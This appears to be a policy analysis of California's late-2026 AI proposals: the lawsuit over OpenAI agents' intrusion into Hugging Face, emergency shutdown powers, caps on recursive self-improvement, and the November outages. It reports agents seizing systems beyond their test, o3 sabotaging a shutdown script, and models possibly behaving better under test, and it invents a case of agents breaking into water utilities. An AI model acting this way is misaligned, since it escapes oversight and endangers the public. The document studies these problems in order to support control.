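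Even with more familiar products, courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The California decision is more relevant to Bonta, but lead paint was in many homes, whereas the July intrusion did most of its damage to one company. He will probably have to prove a continuing danger to the public, and the other loss-of-control incidents may be better evidence of that than Hugging Face's losses.

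The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised. The company can argue that the agents in the test ran without the safeguards in its commercial products and that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Bonta needs statements from OpenAI about how safely it develops and tests models, or evidence that customers would have understood its promises to cover that work. A coalition of state attorneys general alleged that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI describes the model as an internal prototype, and whether it was released could affect whether consumer protection law applies.

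Some of the most useful evidence for Bonta is in OpenAI's own technical report. It includes the advice on 27 June not to stop the test and the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which both bear on whether OpenAI ignored chances to prevent the attack. Another company's lawyers might therefore conclude that it should publish less after its own incident. A legal duty to report would limit the resulting loss of information, because the company would have to give the state an account whether or not it published one.

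Vartanian argues that lawsuits are not enough because they come after the damage, and also wants mandatory incident reporting and outside audits. Bonta filed the suit on 16 November. By 19 November, OpenAI had responded through its spokesperson, and the court had not ruled on either claim.

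## Emergency power to shut down a model

Bonta's lawsuit could take years to change how OpenAI works. For urgent dangers, the November report recommends two measures that press coverage tends to merge into one "kill switch". Developers would have to keep a tested way to contain and stop their own models, and the state could order a developer to stop a dangerous model immediately.

The California governor's press release calls the companies' part "verified risk-containment protocols". These are plans for restricting what a model can do and, if that fails, turning it off. "Verified" presumably means that an IVO has tested the plan, since Newsom had asked about that in September. Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses have to keep. That comparison fits the developer's duty, but the state's power is more like a fire marshal's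 authority to close a building against its owner's wishes.

In a fast-moving incident, the developer's duty probably matters more than the state's power. In July, OpenAI's agents took three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems. Even if OpenAI had noticed on the first day, a 48-hour reporting deadline could have used up two of those days, and officials would then have needed time to understand the report. Johnson reported that the state's power is meant for companies that refuse to act. It is most useful when the danger lasts for days.

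### A brake with several settings

Newsom doubts that a kill switch exists. "No one can find it," he said at a Politico event in San Francisco on 1 December, according to *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan* (McCormick, 2026). He wants "an emergency brake that can throttle" a system before anyone shuts it down completely. For example, a developer might first cut its agents off from the internet, then withdraw one feature or pause one training run, and turn off the whole model only if that failed.

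Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reported in September that an emergency shutoff might not be technically feasible. Feasibility depends on what the shutoff has to do. Stopping a model on a company's own servers is routine. Developers retire old models all the time, and OpenAI took offline the internal service that its agents had seized in July. Finding everything that an agent has left running on other people's machines is much harder.

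The shutdown control also has to be out of the agents' reach. Agents that could take administrator control of an internal service might also have disabled a stop command that ran through it. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. A stop control on separate hardware that staff operate by hand would be harder to sabotage than one on the agents' network.

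Verifiers could test all this with surprise drills. Suppose an IVO asks a company to stop 30,000 internal agents, about the number Anthropic had running at any one time in August. If the command reached 99.9 percent of them, 30 agents would still be working. Unlike a written plan, the drill would show how long the company takes to notice them and whether it can tell what they are doing.

### The duty in SB 1047 and the power in a federal bill

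SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have let state officials order a shutdown directly. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the California Legislature's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce these duties.

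Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to use open models if they feared that someone could delete them. By then Senator Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to disable copies that others had downloaded, which they could not have done anyway. But the limit also meant that the duty offered no protection once a dangerous model's weights were public.

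SB 1047 would also have required data centre operators to be able to cut off the computing resources a customer was using to train or run such a model. This requirement would be a useful addition to the November proposal, because the state could turn to the operator when a developer refuses to act.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an emergency order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according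 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, while the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "the system" means a single model, a new one could not qualify in its first months on the market, when people know least about it. California's legislators should avoid both gaps, since a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

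### From trigger to appeal

An emergency order needs rules for every step from the trigger to the appeal. The 85-page November report is more detailed than the governor's summary, but only a statute can give any of these steps legal force.

| Step | What Newsom's office and Johnson describe | What a bill has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system | How serious the danger must be, and whether a weak response counts as refusal |
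| Decision | "The state", or "state officials" | Which official signs the order |
| Evidence | Wider incident reporting and independent testing, which would give officials more to go on | How certain the official must be |
| What must stop | The model | Whether an order can also reach training and internal use, and what may continue |
| Compliance | Developers demonstrate beforehand that they can shut a model down | Who checks that it stays off, and the penalty for defiance |
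| Lifting and appeal | No procedure | What the company must prove to restart, and how soon it gets a hearing |

These choices will come up soon, since at least four legislators have drafted bills based on the report, according to McCormick. Newsom also planned an executive order for the second week of December to prepare state agencies before any bill passes, as KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported.

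The trigger is hard to define because few companies will refuse outright to contain a dangerous model. In July OpenAI added restrictions and restarted its tests two days later, apparently believing that it had dealt with the problem. If the law applied only when a company refused outright, the state could not have kept those tests paused. In the reactions collected by the Governor of California, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project lists both emergency orders and authority "to require corrective action" among the proposals. Officials could use this authority to demand a specific repair before the disagreement became an emergency.

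Food safety law shows one way to structure the decision to shut down a model. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a company to recall dangerous food. It must first give the company a chance to do so voluntarily, only the head of the agency can order the recall, and the company can have an informal hearing within two days. The agency issued its first such order in 2018. Companies probably cooperate more readily when they know an order could follow, so a shutdown power may be worth having even if the state hardly ever uses it.

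California has already taken one AI product out of service. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. The DMV accused Cruise of not initially showing it the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The DMV might have acted within days if it had had its own source of evidence. An embedded verifier could be that source for a frontier model, provided the law lets the verifier report directly to the state.

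Anyone can check whether a public service has been shut down by trying to use it. Checking whether a company has stopped using the model internally is harder, because a verifier would need to see the company's computing records and perhaps compare them with the electricity use of its data centres. Cloud companies could confirm whether a customer's machines had stopped.

The DMV set no end date for Cruise's suspension, and the company never resumed its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The suspension was only one reason, but an open-ended order can do more damage to a company than any fine in SB 53. A bill could prevent some of that damage by making each order lapse after a few days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

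### Copies and servers the state cannot reach

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, as OpenAI did with two models in August 2025. Neither the developer nor California can recall those copies. The state could ask websites to stop offering the model, which would slow its spread, but people who already had it could keep running and sharing it. The state's only effective chance to intervene with an open-weight model is therefore before publication, through testing or an order to delay the release. Stolen weights pose the same problem.

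The location of the servers matters less when the developer is in California, because the state would be ordering a company whose staff can stop machines in Texas or Ireland remotely. The Constitution may limit how far a state can go in this, especially against a company based elsewhere. A developer might go further than the state requires, as Cruise did. The DMV's suspension applied only in California, but two days later the company paused its driverless cars across the country. A less cooperative company might block only Californian customers, which would do little about a cyberattack that could come from anywhere.

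Many customers use models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and some build the models into their own products. A containment protocol therefore has to include those partners. If a developer's contract requires it to give a cloud company 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model, the developer may be able to shut off the model on its own website in minutes while thousands of copies keep running elsewhere.

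The harm a shutdown does to users depends on what they use the model for. A student can wait a week for help with an essay, but a hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent messages from patients may not be able to wait an hour. The best protection is a substitute, usually an older model without the fault. Developers could keep one ready, and verifiers could include switching to it in their drills. Hospitals should have a fallback because a model can also become unavailable by accident.

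### A hypothetical case

The following case, including its company and figures, is invented. In it, the legislature has adopted the November proposals and filled their gaps by naming a decision-maker, limiting orders to five days and requiring a prompt hearing.

A large frontier developer finds that its internal agents have used stolen passwords to enter the networks of two water utilities. It cuts the agents off from the internet and, because people could be hurt, reports the incident within 24 hours. It leaves the public version of the model running, since no customer has complained.

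On Tuesday an embedded verifier finds the same behaviour in two customers' records and tells Cal OES. Officials ask the company to withdraw the feature that lets the model run commands on other computers. The company replies that a new filter has solved the problem, but the verifier gets past the filter in an afternoon.

That evening the director of Cal OES has two options. Turning off the whole model would cost the company and its customers an estimated $60 million a day, or $300 million over five days. Withdrawing only the command feature would cost $20 million a day, or $100 million. If an attack on the utilities would do $2 billion of damage, and either order would prevent it, the break-even points are

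- full shutdown: $300 million / $2 billion = 15 percent
- command feature only: $100 million / $2 billion = 5 percent.

Counting only financial costs, then, a full shutdown makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 15 percent, while the narrower order is worthwhile above 5 percent. The director cannot know the exact chance but is confident that it exceeds 5 percent, and deaths would add to the damage. The order therefore suspends the command feature for both customers and the company's own agents, but a hospital can still use the model to draft letters.

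On Wednesday the verifier finds 40 agents still running on a research system the company had overlooked, and the company stops them. At Thursday's hearing the company argues the order is too broad. The judge upholds it but lets one customer, a power company, keep using the feature under human supervision.

By Sunday the company has retrained the model. The verifier runs 500 trials of the situation that led to the break-ins, and the model never attempts another. Zero failures in 500 independent trials suggests a true failure rate below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence, as long as the trials resemble real use and the model isn't behaving better because it recognises a test. That last condition is hard to check, so Cal OES lets the company restore the feature to 5 percent of customers first and to the rest a week later.

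A real emergency might be harder for the state to handle than this case. Here, the verifier found the fault in a day, a partial order was enough, and nobody had copied the model. If the agents had placed copies on outside servers, the order would have stopped the company's service but left those copies running.

### Error, political pressure and the question of a court

Charlie Bullock of LawAI had expected the kill-switch proposal to be "kind of silly / not useful", but after reading the report he was "pleasantly surprised" and found "very useful things about how emergency shutdown authorities should work". His comments come from a social media post that Newsom's office included in a collection of praise, and he did not explain which advice had changed his mind. His praise still counts for more than praise from people who already wanted the policy, because he was initially sceptical.

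Officials could shut down a harmless model by mistake, because they would have to decide quickly, on incomplete evidence about a technology that its own developers do not fully understand. Newsom's graduated brake is a good answer to this, though not a complete one, since an official who can order a small restriction has less reason to order a large one. Lawmakers might still need to specify whether a company can claim compensation for an order that turns out to be baseless.

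Another danger is that a hostile government or an extortionist might try to take over a control that can stop a widely used model in minutes. It would be safer for the state to send its order to named people at the company, who would then stop the model themselves, than to have its own switch. The order would take a little longer to carry out, but a hacker who broke into Cal OES could not turn off a hospital's software.

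Political abuse is the hardest objection to answer, because an official could abuse the power without issuing an order. A governor could hint at a shutdown to a company that had criticised him or supported his opponent, and the company might give in without telling anyone. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and his successors will have political ambitions too. Requiring written reasons and publishing them once it is safe would discourage poorly justified orders but do less to prevent private threats. Giving the decision to an official whom the governor could not easily dismiss would help with both.

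A court could also act as a check. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before blocking a model. That is strong protection against abuse, but a judge who has never seen such a case may need days to decide it, and July's intrusion was over within three days. California could let an official stop a model immediately for, say, 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A bad order could then cost a company three days' business, but the state could repay the loss.

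## Limits on AI that develops its own successors

Besides emergency orders that can stop existing models, the November report proposes a power over how companies develop new ones. Newsom's office wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". AI already does a good deal of the work on new models, so a bill has to distinguish that scenario from research that companies do every day.

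### From coding assistant to research director

Suppose a developer wants to train its next model with less computing power. It could give AI a small part in this work or a very large one:

- As a coding assistant, AI writes the program for an experiment that a researcher has thought of. The researcher checks the code, runs it and interprets the result.
- As an experimenter, AI works towards a goal that a researcher has set. Agents might try 200 variations overnight and recommend one, and the researcher decides whether to use it in the next model.
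- As a research director, AI chooses the goal too. Agents decide what to investigate, run the experiments and train a new model, which then takes over their work. Nobody reviews any of it.

Only the research director fits Newsom's definition. The assistant and the experimenter are already common. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown's CSET on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes leading companies using each generation of AI to help build the next. The experts disagreed about how far this could go.

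The words "without human input" will create a loophole in a statute. A researcher who approves all 200 variations without reading them has still provided some human input, so a developer could use such approvals to stay outside the definition. A better test would be whether a person had enough time and information to say no.

The same model can also assist one team and run a whole project for another. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson therefore asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations would depend on what the agents may do and who checks them, as well as how capable the model is.

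### Whether the proposed cap is a ban

The governor's release describes a "power to cap the development and use" of recursive self-improvement and later mentions authority to cap its "most dangerous modes". But Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal a ban.

The two descriptions are compatible if the state sets the cap at zero for research that no person oversees. But a ban would apply as soon as the law took effect, whereas a power to cap would do nothing until an official used it, and the official might choose a mild limit. The governor's wording is the safer guide because his office chose it for a formal summary, while Bullock was posting his first reaction on social media. The proposal is best understood as giving the state power to limit RSI, which could extend to prohibiting it.

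The proposed transparency duties are broader than the cap because they cover automated AI research in general. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, even if people supervise all of that work. Officials could then see when a company was moving towards recursive self-improvement.

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced a more detailed version, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would publish monthly figures on how much computing power they use for safety and for new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company devotes to RSI and make it wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal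 OES would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name.

It is less clear when the limits would begin. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), Cal OES could impose them only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. If so, officials might spend the most important months collecting evidence and arguing with the companies about it.

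Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would instead temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Representative Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act would ban it nationwide until the federal government has safeguards in place. Offenders would face criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

Campaigners were asking for limits before the November report. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately and to keep the limits until research had made it safe. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) repeated that call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. "Until it is safe" is an understandable demand but a poor legal test, because a company and a campaigner could disagree for years about whether it had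 been met. McNerney's pause, like any temporary measure, will need an end date or a test that someone can apply.

### Why an annual review could come too late

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation develops the next in half the time.

| Generation | Time to develop | Finished at the end of month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 |
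| 2 | 6 months | 18 |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 22.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 months | 23.25 |

However many generations follow, the total never exceeds 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 / (1 - 1/2) = 24.

An annual review in month 12 would cover the first generation, and all the others would come and go before the next review in month 24. Quarterly reviews would cover the second and third generations as they appeared, but all later ones would fall between two reviews.

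The result assumes that each generation takes half as long to develop as the one before and that nothing slows the process. This cannot be literally true, because infinitely many generations would then arrive before month 24, and training runs take time on chips. If every generation took at least three months, there would be four by month 24, and an annual review would still have to cover three new ones at once. If each generation shortened development time by only 20 percent, the full sequence would take 60 months, and the second annual review would cover just one new generation.

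Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort and produces better AI. Davidson's crucial question is whether that loop would keep getting faster without more computing power. If a lab suddenly had ten times as many AI researchers, they might all have to wait for the same chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that better software could plausibly keep accelerating progress even if hardware stayed the same, and recommends putting technical safeguards in place before AI research is fully automated.

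The state could avoid much of the timing problem by tying reviews to new models instead of the calendar. Becker's waiting period comes close to this. If each model in the illustration had to wait three months before working on its successor, the second generation would arrive in month 21 instead of 18, and the third in month 27 instead of 21. A company could produce at most four generations a year, however fast the agents became.

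### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads does not show. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's employee surveys and its data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

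The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. That may be a legitimate business reason, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument. A state official deciding on a cap would need to see the redacted evidence.

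*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may simply have gained from the same kind of training a year later. METR partly allows for this, because it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If Anthropic keeps accelerating well beyond a doubling, the rival explanation will become harder to defend.

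Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to suggest that, on a naive extrapolation, full RSI may be less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the extrapolation starts from a doubling that METR measured mostly on tasks with clear answers and extends it to research that nobody supervises. There is little evidence about that last step. A research director has to decide which problems matter, when to abandon a project and whether a model is fit to use, and mistakes in those decisions may take months to show.

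The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers often express it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A perplexity of 2 is like guessing a coin toss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed Pachocki's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

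These figures show that OpenAI got much better at pretraining, but they don't explain why. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem early in 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This explanation doesn't require any contribution from AI. gw presents it as the baseline that other explanations should have to improve on, not as proven.

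Better prediction also does not necessarily bring an equal gain in capability. Two broad indices of capability show no such break, and on 5 December METR offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the think tank IFP found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but less understanding of how much this would speed up AI or what harm it might do. That seems right, and it is a better argument for immediate disclosure than for a strict cap. IFP recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research.

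### What the state could measure and limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to count, because developers already keep track of their chips. A verifier could check the total but would have to decide which computing to include. If a researcher asks an agent to test an idea and the agent starts 50 training runs, the company could classify all of that computing as human research or none of it.

A limit on the share of computing power that research agents can use also loosens as a company grows. With 100,000 chips and a 20 percent limit, the agents could use 20,000. If the company doubled its number of chips to serve more customers, they could use 40,000, even though the research had become no safer. Better algorithms would loosen the limit further by letting agents do more with each chip. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR,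 who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency gains.

The share of research decisions that AI makes without people is closer to what RSI means, but it is hard to measure because research has no natural unit of decision. An agent could make 999 trivial choices about settings while a person made the one choice that mattered, and the lab would look 99.9 percent automated. If a state rule required a person to approve at least half of a lab's experiments, a person might approve all of them and still have no real influence. Someone who approved 400 proposals in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. The state would learn more by asking how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they reject one, since a reviewer who never rejects anything is probably not reviewing much.

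The state could also limit gains in capability, whatever caused them. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposes that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Unlike Türk's call, this proposal at least includes a condition for moving on.

Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid RSI without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in using loss to prevent it. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If the state limited loss alone, labs would put more effort into reinforcement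 learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the delay to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Ivanov estimated the effect of such a limit in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure they would, particularly if a cap led the companies to put all their effort into other methods.

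Testing capabilities directly would avoid this problem, but it is becoming harder to do, as METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A limit on capability would also slow progress that came entirely from human researchers, so it would limit AI in general and RSI only indirectly.

A waiting period needs less measurement than any of these, but companies could evade it too. A developer might call a new model an update of the old one, or let a partly trained model start work on its successor. A bill would have to define what counts as a new model, perhaps by the amount of additional training, and start the wait when the model is first used for research.

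It would make sense to collect several of these figures every month and make the waiting period the first binding limit. A rise in research agents' share of computing power might be harmless by itself. But if reviewers were also spending less time on each decision and capabilities were improving faster, Cal OES would have good reason to lengthen the wait.

### The case against a cap

Becker and Bonta want to give AI "speed limits", as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* puts it. Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring speed, and there is no reliable way yet to do that for AI research. Anthropic sets itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed this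 threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other confidential data. A court would struggle to punish anyone for crossing a threshold if the company and well-informed outsiders cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it.

This objection is strongest against a criminal ban, because companies and their staff need to know in advance exactly what is forbidden. It is weaker against a waiting period or a written order to a named company, since either could make clear what the company had to do. Officials might still impose either one at the wrong time.

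A cap would also delay any benefits of faster research. If it halved the pace of progress, an advance a year away would take two years. Some of the lost work could be on safety, because the agents that make training more efficient can also look for security holes or build tools for monitoring other agents. The state could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to classify more of their work that way. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. The evaluators who verify Becker's monthly reports would have to decide each month whether such work qualified for the exemption.

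Waiting also carries political risks. IFP worries that disruption from AI could cause a backlash and lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. If officials prepared a narrow limit in advance, they might avoid a much cruder measure after a serious accident.

The objection that research would move elsewhere is harder to answer. A developer might keep its headquarters in San Francisco and build its automated research group in another state or country. A rival that had never operated in California would be outside the state's reach, and might overtake the companies that obeyed the cap. Khanna's federal ban would remove the reason to move between states but not the reason to go abroad. Brakel accepts that an international agreement would have to involve both China and the United States, and wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify it.

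Those companies still include several of the world's leading labs, and moving would be expensive for them. Few would relocate hundreds of researchers to avoid a monthly report or a wait of a few weeks. A long pause that applied only in California would give them a much stronger reason to leave, and if they did, the state would no longer be able to monitor the research that concerned it most.

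## The outages of November 2026 and the dispute over their cause

Newsom released his plan in Washington after several days of outages in American computer systems. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, reported a disruption on every weekday from Thursday 12 November to Tuesday 17 November. On the day of the release, senior security officials told Congress that nobody had attacked the country. They blamed the outages on upgrades and patches (changes that repair faults in software), and partly blamed AI for the number of patches. The findings published by early December support the explanation about upgrades and patches much better than the one about AI.

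### Microsoft's email servers, 12 November

On Thursday morning Microsoft began investigating problems with Exchange Online, its email service for organisations around the world. The failure also affected Teams, SharePoint and Copilot, the company's AI assistant. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that some customers were cut off for just under a day. On Friday evening, more than 30 hours after the investigation began, Microsoft still could not say when it would finish the repair (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Outage*).

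Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, blames a hidden Windows defect that made the servers directing traffic to Exchange Online stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary events had increased the load on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. When servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere.

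That last step can turn a small failure into a large one. Suppose ten servers are each running at 85 percent of capacity. If two fail, the other eight each have to run at about 106 percent, so they fail too.

Microsoft had encountered the bug before, according to *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026). The company therefore still has to explain why such an important system was exposed to it.

### The halt to flights, 13 November

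At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026).

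On Saturday Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a fuller account to a House committee on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians had tried and failed to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and had trouble configuring it because of a flaw in the fibre optic line. A technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and messages then flooded the network through a backup copper line. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the older equipment could handle.

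The companies disagree about what caused the outages. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that manages the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent replacement of a copper line with fibre. HPE, which made the new device, says the device is not a router and worked "exactly as it was configured", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to change its software, but would not name the manufacturer to Burke. HPE says the request does not concern any of its routers.

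Bedford blamed both the installation and a "design flaw" that appeared only when three elements combined. The design flaw seems more serious. Better training might have stopped the technician from forcing the installation, but one mistake at a remote site should not be able to halt flights across the country. The government told reporters that 68 similar installations had caused no problems, but MPR News reports that a router that technicians had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also had problems. If those problems began before 13 November, which is unclear, the FAA had a warning.

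### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, 16 and 17 November

On Monday thousands of people had trouble with online accounts at several large banks. The cause was a "technical issue" at JPMorgan Chase, which denied that it was a cyberattack, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). Customers of other banks were affected because a payment requires both banks' systems to be working. A U.S. Bank customer sending money to a Chase customer through Zelle, a payment network, might have had to wait even though U.S. Bank and Zelle were both working.

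Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (2026) reports that JPMorgan had restored normal processing by Tuesday and describes the fault as software-related. It omits the most useful details, which are what the fault was and whether the bank had just changed something.

On Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, lost the use of NSANet, its internal network for classified information. The NSA called this a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important work continued, but it closed its headquarters to most employees by the evening. On Wednesday the network was running, but managers still staggered arrivals because logging in strained it most, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*.

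Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the maintenance involved PHP, a common programming language. A source familiar with the situation confirmed this to Matishak. Nobody has said publicly whether a person or an AI system found the vulnerability that prompted the maintenance.

Two smaller failures, which would have attracted little attention in an ordinary week, added to the impression of a crisis. Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare went down on Tuesday after an internal update, and an outage at United Airlines delayed departures (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

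### Real cyberattacks in the same period

Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* that by 18 November security researchers had found that attackers had broken into the websites of at least 178 organisations, including Fox News and IKEA. There is no evidence that these break-ins caused any of the outages. A hacked shopping site has little to do with a misconfigured router in Arkansas, but people who read about both on the same day could easily assume a single attack. Tangermann also describes rumours of a coming blackout and panic buying at Costco.

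### What officials told Congress on 18 November

At the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats, members of both parties wanted to know whether a foreign adversary was secretly behind the outages, according to Matishak (2026) in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*.

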